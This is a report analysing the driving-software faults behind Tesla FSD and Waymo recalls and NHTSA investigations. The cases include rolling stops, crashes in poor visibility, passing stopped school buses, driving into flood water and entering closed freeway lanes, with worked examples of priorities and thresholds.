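The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an earlier version of the driver-assistance system Tesla now sells as FSD (Supervised). Both are Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. Tesla's robotaxis use a driverless version, and nobody in the car is responsible for correcting its mistakes.

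### The rolling-stop recall

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could enter an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph if all of these conditions held:

- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
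- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. Tesla released the function in October 2020. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it agreed to disable the function through a software update, in a recall that covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

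The fault was in the objective, because a car that perceived the junction perfectly would still have broken the law. The conditions do limit the danger, since a car at 5.6 mph can stop in less than 2 metres by the stopping-distance formula used earlier for fog. But several of the conditions depend on perception. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the car would keep rolling as if no cyclist were there. A full stop would have given the software more time to detect the cyclist, so the function also removed some protection against sensor error.

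Disabling the function did not guarantee full stops. Under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The reasons included failing to stop completely, driving straight from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits.

### Learning to roll through stop signs from people

Since 2024 Tesla has used end-to-end networks, which may not have a separate rolling-stop function that engineers can switch off. A network trained by imitation can learn to make rolling stops from the drivers it copies.

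Engineers could give recordings of full stops more weight in training, but the weight has to depend on the situation. Suppose drivers stop fully at 60% of junctions with other traffic and at 2% of empty ones, and the data contain equal numbers of each. Full stops then make up 31% of the examples. Counting each one 2.3 times would raise their share to just over half. At empty junctions, however, full stops would still make up less than 5% of the weighted examples, so the network would learn to roll through. Full stops there would need a weight of more than 49 to become the majority.

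Developers could also record drivers told to stop every time, penalize rolling stops in simulation, or add a hand-coded check on the network's plan. The 2022 recall report predates Tesla's end-to-end networks, so it can't show which of these methods Tesla has used since.

A car that slows and rolls through a junction has probably detected the stop sign, whereas one that never slows may have missed it. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed an 82-year-old. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but not whether it was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. That is too little information to attribute the crash to either the driving objective or a perception error.

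### Driving profiles and speed

Drivers could turn on the rolling stop, and Tesla still lets them choose part of the driving objective. FSD has selectable profiles that change how assertively the car drives. In October 2025 Tesla added one called "Mad Max", which Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) describes as ignoring speed limits. In reward-function terms, a faster profile gives more weight to saving time and less to obeying the speed limit.

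Tesla began rolling out FSD version 15 in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that list improved speed handling for each profile but give no speeds. The car can now slow down when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile, and if the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows there. A car that already kept to the limit would have little reason to slow for a camera, so the feature suggests that Tesla expects some cars to be speeding when they reach one.

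The same notes list less strict attention monitoring in the faster profiles. The combination could increase risk in two ways, by creating more dangerous situations and by making drivers less likely to catch them. Suppose a faster profile produces 20% more dangerous situations, and drivers catch 90% of them instead of 95%. The share they miss would double from 5% to 10%, so the number they miss would rise by a factor of 1.2 × 2, or 2.4. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a faster profile needs a more attentive driver.

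Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla has promised its cars in Europe will drive no more than 10% above the speed limit. Driving 10% faster gives a car 21% more kinetic energy. Keeping the promise depends on reading the limit correctly, and the article reports that tests in Belgium and Denmark found that Teslas can struggle with speed limits and road signs. If a car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h one, a 10% allowance lets it drive at 55 km/h, which is 83% over the real limit.

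### Crashes in sun glare, fog and dust

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. The agency has been investigating this software since October 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | A Tesla using FSD is in a fatal crash in reduced visibility |
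| June 27, 2024 | Tesla files a report of the crash with NHTSA |
| June 28, 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detection software |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary investigation into four crashes |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes under review |
| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12 |

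When NHTSA opened its investigation, it reported that the first four crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) extends the investigation to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. The engineering analysis was still open in October 2026.

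In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning is of little use to a driver. At 65 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 128 metres to stop. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver would need the alert at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed.

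Tesla estimated that its updated detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA has doubts about both the original and the updated versions. It also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

Part of the problem may be how Tesla balanced missed warnings against false ones. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. Setting a threshold to reduce false alarms generally means missing more real problems. NHTSA also requested the size of the training datasets for two versions of the detection software, which suggests that Tesla trained both versions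 on examples instead of writing all their rules by hand.

The letter lists public statements that could make drivers trust the system too much. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the company posted that the system could drive in whiteouts. NHTSA asked Tesla whether these statements were accurate. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

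### The argument over cameras alone

People drive mainly by sight, and road signs, signals and lane markings are designed for human eyes, so cameras and a good enough network should in principle be enough for driving. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, and a camera-only system doesn't have to reconcile conflicting radar and camera readings.

Cheap sensors also let Tesla collect data from a very large fleet. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. It argued that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, however rare. But more recordings can't restore information that the cameras failed to capture.

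According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The term appears to mean that the network uses raw readings from the image sensor, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses. Using raw readings would help much less in fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

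For version 15, Tesla credits an improved image network with reducing "critical interventions" by a factor of 25. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or explained what it compared. Tesla's figures, which nobody outside the company has audited, show that cars with FSD engaged travel about nine times as many miles per major collision as the average US driver, but only about three times as many as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Those figures cover FSD with a supervising driver, so they don't show how well the camera-only system would drive unsupervised.

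The case for adding lidar and radar is that they fail in different ways from cameras. Radar, for example, is much less affected by glare, fog and dust. In the simulated tests described earlier, adding lidar or radar to cameras reduced failures. Musk has acknowledged that cameras have trouble detecting small animals on dark roads, according to Dagens PS.

Tesla may have its own evidence about the limits of camera-only sensing. During the preliminary investigation, it gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits. NHTSA has asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The title suggests that radar improves safety, but it doesn't show how many crashes radar would have prevented or in what conditions.

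Radar isn't a complete solution either. US regulators began investigating Tesla collisions with parked emergency vehicles in 2021, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla only began removing radar in the middle of that year, so many of the cars in the early collisions probably still had it.

Individual crashes seldom settle the argument. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends cautions that nobody had confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed.

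Early reports can also be wrong. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman, local authorities said its driver assistance had been engaged. The NTSB preliminarily found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Engadget, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

The nine visibility crashes are good evidence that Tesla's cameras and warnings have failed together in ordinary conditions. They don't show how often this happens, or whether cars with radar do better on the same roads in the same weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help it estimate how often the failures occur. To find out whether cars with radar do better, it would need data from a comparable fleet with radar.

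### Red lights and driving on the wrong side

NHTSA opened another investigation on October 7, 2025, into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. These injured 23 people and killed nobody. Some reports involve more than one type of violation, so they appear in more than one row of the table.

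| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or attempting to run a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints suggest perception errors. One driver in Houston told NHTSA that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals", according to Carrier Management (2025). Others alleged that the car's screen showed the wrong signal colour.

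In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. The software may have mistaken the light for green or responded to a signal meant for another lane. Or it may have detected the red light correctly but moved off in response to another cue, such as cars starting to move in the next lane. A network trained by imitation could learn such a cue because traffic in neighbouring lanes often starts at the same time.

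Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. The repeated failures at this junction suggest a local cause, such as an unusual arrangement of signals or an error in the map, rather than a general tendency to run red lights.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash that includes how the software classified signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the software planned to do. The answers could show whether the software's driving style or a sensing error was responsible, but NHTSA was still asking for them two months after opening the case. Electrek (2026) reported in February that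 Tesla's deadline to reply had been extended a second time.

Version 15 may make the on-screen evidence harder to interpret. Earlier versions drew the cars, lanes and objects that FSD had detected. The new display is a realistic video generated by the same network that drives the car. A driver who sees a red light in the video can't be sure that the light affected the car's planned path correctly, so the logs would be even more important.

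NHTSA is also examining whether these manoeuvres give a supervising driver enough time to intervene. A car that pulls away from a standstill at 2 m/s² travels 4 metres in two seconds, so it may already be in the junction when the driver brakes, even if the rules make the driver responsible.

Outsiders have little information for checking Tesla's explanations. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. NHTSA has also been investigating whether Tesla files its crash reports on time (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash seven months after it happened.

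### Robotaxis in school zones

Tesla's software sets the speed of its robotaxis, so passengers can't be blamed if one speeds. The driverless fleet includes Model Ys and the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

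After Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025, videos appeared to show a car speeding and using the wrong lane, and NHTSA asked the company for information (*Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane*, Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025). Tesla asked the agency to keep its answers to safety questions about the service confidential.

If the school-zone allegations are true, the cars' speeds could help identify the cause. Suppose a street's limit drops from 35 mph to 20 mph when children are arriving at school. A robotaxi that drives past at 35 mph has probably missed the sign or failed to recognize that the lower limit applied. One that slows to 23 mph has probably detected the zone, and if it also drives a few miles per hour over the limit elsewhere, Tesla may have trained or programmed it to allow some speeding. Three videos and one complaint are too few to establish such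 a pattern. NHTSA would need the cars' logs, including the speed limit the software was using.

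## Three Waymo recalls

Waymo recalled its driving software three times between December 2025 and June 2026, after its driverless cars passed stopped school buses, drove into flood water and entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could carry out the recalls by changing the software or keeping the cars off certain roads, and nobody had to take a car to a garage.

Waymo left the cause field blank in each recall report, but it did describe the defects. In the flood case, and in the school bus cases that Waymo attributes to the defect, the car detected the hazard and responded to it, then drove on anyway. The freeway cases are more mixed.

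### Two rules that conflicted at school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or began to stop. But the software had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was yielding, the software could classify it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

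Both rules are reasonable, but the wrong one took priority. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that emergency officials in San Francisco had grown frustrated with Waymo's cars for blocking first responders.

| What the software concludes | Moving out of the way comes first | Staying stopped comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not in anyone's way | Stays stopped | Stays stopped |
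| The car is in the way | Drives past the bus | Stays stopped |

The wrong order makes no difference until the software infers that the car is in the way. According to Waymo's report, the features had existed for some time, but the cars did not begin driving past buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, which led it to infer that the car was in the way during these encounters.

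The new predictions may have been at least as accurate as the old ones. A school bus driver intends to move off once the children are aboard, so even a correct prediction could have made the car seem to be in the way. In that case the fault would lie entirely in the objective.

Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. Waymo reports 12 citations for this behaviour, from September 25 to November 14, and no collisions.

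Such a fault is easy to miss before release. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. At 3,000 times a week, they would have met about 21,000 buses in the seven weeks of those citations, or 1,750 for each citation. A test of 1,000 encounters would then have had a 56% chance of producing no citable event. The true failure rate was higher, because at least the first event led to no citation, but the fault could still have been rare enough not to appear in a modest test.

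The update ranked staying stopped for an active school bus above moving out of another vehicle's way. As with the ranked rules described earlier, the right order protects against errors that affect lower-ranked rules, because the car now stays stopped even if it wrongly predicts that it is blocking the bus. But under the new order, a car waiting for a school bus should also hold up an ambulance behind it, unless the car can pull aside without passing the bus.

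The higher-ranked rule works only if the software detects that the bus's signals are on. The fix did not change that, although Waymo says the same release included other improvements around school buses.

### Violations with other causes

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update. Austin's school district wrote in a letter on November 20 that five incidents that month had followed Waymo's software updates (Republic World, *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, 2026). Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because Waymo installed the fix gradually, but that can't explain the violations in December, January and March. By late January, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had documented nine (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

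According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), the Atlanta count starts in May 2025. That is three months before the release that Waymo blames, so the earliest incidents probably had another cause.

The cars may not have been able to see the signals. In the incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation in October 2025, a Waymo stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which its car approached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. If so, the car lacked information it needed, and reordering two rules would not fix that. But the car had stopped next to a school bus, so a more cautious policy could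 have treated the bus as if its signals were on until it had a clear view.

Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo also met the Austin district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was working on how the car recognises the signals as well as how it responds to them.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

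A third cause was human. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up students on the opposite side of an undivided road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, in clear weather and daylight.

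The Waymo then sent a question to remote assistance staff, who give driverless cars information or advice from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

The software correctly stopped and requested help. The agent responsible for resolving the uncertainty gave a wrong answer, which in this report's terms worked like a sensor error because it gave the car false information about the road. This account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer.

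Even so, a wrong answer need not have moved the car. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and remote staff answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

These percentages are invented, but a car should stay stopped if its software estimates a one-in-three chance that children are boarding. If it drove on, the software must have started with a much lower estimate or treated the answer as conclusive. The NTSB's account doesn't give the software's estimate.

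A safer design would require more evidence to proceed than to wait. A "Yes" could be enough to keep the car waiting, but after a "No" the car could ask a different agent or wait until the lights went off. This would cause some needless delay behind parked buses.

School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote staff. Remote staff can also help. After the Santa Monica collision in January, a remote agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

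Five human drivers in Austin also passed the same bus, four of them before the remote agent had answered. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said that Waymo performs better than human drivers around school buses, and that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

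Testing that claim would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus. At 10,000 violations a year, human drivers would commit about 5,000 in half a year, while Waymo's cars committed about two dozen between August and January. Waymo's rate was therefore lower only if its cars made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that met the district's stopped buses. Peña also said that human violations had fallen, which would raise the share required. Waymo has not published its share of that traffic.

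### NHTSA's query about the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

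That is a bad sign, but the fix may still have had some effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and there were about nine months of school after it. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 27 in the second, the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three even though most incidents came after the fix. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA's filing marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

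Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB is investigating an incident on March 25, so the clean period lasted about seven months, including the summer holidays. Some violations also receive no citation, including the September 22 event, which Waymo found through its own monitoring. A count of such events from that monitoring, before and after the fix, would be much stronger evidence.

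### Slowing for flood water without stopping

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that a car on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to drive through. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system.

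The software had detected the water, so perception had not failed completely, but the depth may still have been uncertain. The water's surface hides the road, so a puddle and a flooded dip can look alike from a distance.

The report doesn't explain why the car entered the water, but it mentions faster roads, and the greater danger of stopping there may be part of the reason. In an invented example, the penalty is 1,000 for entering impassable water, 1 for stopping on a quiet street, and 20 for stopping on a fast road. The car should then stop on the quiet street if the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 0.1%, but on the fast road only if it exceeds 2%. At a 1% chance, the same policy would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road.

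Braking hard for water can cause a rear-end collision. At 40 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 36 metres to stop. If the driver behind is one second back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the two cars collide with a speed difference of about 20 mph. Braking at 2 m/s² would give the driver behind enough room, but the car would need about 89 metres to stop, so it would have to detect the water much earlier.

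A stopped car is also still an obstacle, as when a Waymo stopped on US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Stopping whenever the software is unsure is not a general solution either. According to Lung and Carlson, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out.

Slowing first is therefore a sensible response to possible flood water, provided that the car reassesses whether to stop as it gets closer. By the time it is moving at 10 mph, any traffic directly behind has usually slowed too, so the penalty for stopping is much lower than at 40 mph. The car also has a closer view of the water. In the example, the penalty might fall from 20 to near 1, and the car should stop. A policy that kept using the full-speed penalty would drive into the water.

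Other explanations fit equally well. The software may have underestimated the chance that the water was impassable, or the policy may have learned to slow for water from drivers who mostly encountered puddles. Slowing makes a car less likely to skid on a thin layer of water but does little to keep it from stalling or floating in deep water.

Waymo's first remedy, starting April 20, was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions where they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

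Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after the limits were in place, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas as a result, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS News doesn't report the speed limits on those streets, so it is unclear whether the problem extended to slower streets, beyond the defect in the recall report, or the weather controls failed to keep cars off faster ones.

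### Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron reported that Pierre Kreitmann, Waymo's software engineering director, said at the launch that collisions are more severe on freeways than on city streets, and that construction and police activity can also differ there. The freeway rides later stopped because of problems involving construction zones and police vehicles.

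Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 events on three days.

| Date | Place | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11, 2026 | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| April 19, 2026 | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| May 18, 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |

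The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, so the failure began with perception. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report doesn't name the other hazards or specify which explanation applies to which car.

Some of these cars may have failed only because both errors were present. Suppose a car is following a truck that keeps braking, and the lane beside it is empty because it is closed. If the car's policy sets too low a penalty for entering a closed lane and also underestimates the chance that the lane is closed, the car could drive through the cones, even if it would have stayed behind the truck with only one of those errors.

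Moving into an empty lane usually looks like the safest way to avoid a hazard, and a closed lane is empty for most of its length. A policy that has learned to move away from hazards could therefore tend to enter closed lanes unless it gives the cones enough weight.

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a scene that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, and a rare mistake can become a cluster within hours. If seven human drivers went through the same cones, investigators would instead suspect a problem with the cones. Waymo can warn all its other cars as soon as it notices the first mistake, which nobody can do for human drivers, but on April 19 and May 18 this did not happen in time to stop the cars that followed.

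Elliot Slade, a passenger, described one such error to CBS News. He said that in May his Waymo drove through a construction zone in the Bay Area, with signs, lights and police in the distance, and sped up. Police chased the car before it left the freeway.

### The return to freeways and California's ban

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help it learn of closures and respond to them. The changes did not prevent the Bay Area events a month later. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall. NHTSA (2026) treated the restriction as the interim remedy in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*.

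In the first version of the recall report, submitted on June 17, Waymo promised improvements in general terms. The July version describes three software changes. The cars would recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down limits the damage when the other two changes fail, because a car at 25 mph has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph.

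Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* dates the return to July. Based on public reports, the fix appears to have worked for about four months, until three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5.

The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, which is called a traffic break. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that footage showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

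The second incident involved a different skill from recognising cones. In a traffic break, a patrol car drives slowly to signal other drivers to stay behind it. Software that treats the patrol car as just another slow vehicle will try to pass it, even if it has measured the patrol car's position and speed perfectly. Waymo's July report listed a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the Waymo car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280 if the Waymo car there had detected no such zone.

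On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways, for both testing and service. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

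Waymo said that the US 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them largely isolated. It is hard to accept that they were largely isolated, because the department cited a recurrence after corrective action and Waymo's own report had already listed 13 entries. None of the reported entries injured anyone, but a construction crew standing in a closed lane relies on cars staying out of it, so the absence of injuries partly reflects where the workers happened to be.

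To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. As of November 18, neither Waymo nor the department had said when freeway rides would resume. Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### Software fixes compared with operating limits

Waymo used different mixtures of remedies in the three recalls.

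| Recall | Software change | Operating limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Staying stopped comes before clearing the way | None in the recall report | Most incidents that NHTSA identified came after the fix |
| Flood water | Still in development in May 2026 | Weather controls and map changes | Waymo paused service in two states in May |
| Freeway construction | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed | Freeway restrictions, then better information on planned closures | Cars entered a closure again in November |

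An operating limit narrows the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive. The company can apply one within hours, without knowing whether perception or the objective was at fault. For example, keeping every car off freeways prevents all entries into closed freeway lanes. A software fix has to address the right cause, and the school bus case suggests that one kind of violation can have several causes.

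Limits work best when the boundary is easy to identify, as with a freeway, which is on the map and doesn't move. The location of flood water depends on rain and drainage, so a weather-based limit requires a forecast and knowledge of which roads flood. Maps of planned closures can keep a car out of roadworks that the authorities announced, but the car still has to recognise a closure for itself when a crew starts late, moves its cones or responds to a burst pipe.

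Before the school bus recall, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. NHTSA's director of defects investigation, Tanya Topka, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to, and whether it would file a recall for its fix. Waymo filed the recall but refused to stop driving during those hours.

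The request covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours, and would have removed cars even from streets where no school bus runs. A narrower limit might have kept most of the benefit. Bus routes and timetables are known in advance, so Waymo could have routed its cars away from scheduled stops when buses use them, much as it used maps for floods and planned roadworks. None of the recall documents mentions this option.

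Waymo's reasons for refusing included its belief that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Its safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before it decided on the recall. But a comparison with humans can't settle whether a known fault justifies a temporary limit. Such a limit may be worth imposing even on a fleet with a better record than human drivers, if it would prevent some violations and its drawbacks are tolerable.

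Waymo also responded to NHTSA's query by supporting further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The August release is a good reason to have that discussion, because it changed the software's predictions of other road users and exposed a wrong priority in another part that had previously caused no known problems. Each later release could expose a flaw in an earlier fix in the same way.

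### Whether the learned models were at fault

Waymo's 2025 account of its driving AI describes a large trained system, the Waymo Foundation Model, in which two networks process sensor data. A sensor-fusion network combines camera, lidar and radar data and is designed for quick reactions. A vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both supply information to a third network, which predicts how other road users will move, maps the road and proposes paths for the car. The separate onboard layer described earlier then checks the proposed path. Waymo trains large versions of these models and uses them to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

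Learned components could therefore have contributed to all three defects. The third network's tasks include predicting what a school bus will do, and the vision-language model should help recognise a closed ramp. The decision to slow for water could come from a network trained on human driving, a reward used in simulation, or a threshold written by an engineer.

The recall filings do not show whether a learned component was at fault. They identify the component only as the automated driving system or its software. Phrases such as "features that avoid impeding progress of priority vehicles" and "does not prioritize moving" sound like hand-written rules, but a company could describe learned behavior in the same words. Waymo also describes its AI only in general terms and doesn't specify which models were in the recalled releases.

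The difference affects how far anyone can trust a fix. If a written rule sets the car's priorities at a school bus, an engineer can reverse their order and check the code, and the new order will hold whenever the software recognises the bus's signals. If the priorities came from training, Waymo would have to change the examples or rewards, retrain, and measure how often the old behaviour returns. If the old version failed once per 1,750 encounters, Waymo would need about 5,250 encounters without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the new version fails less often.
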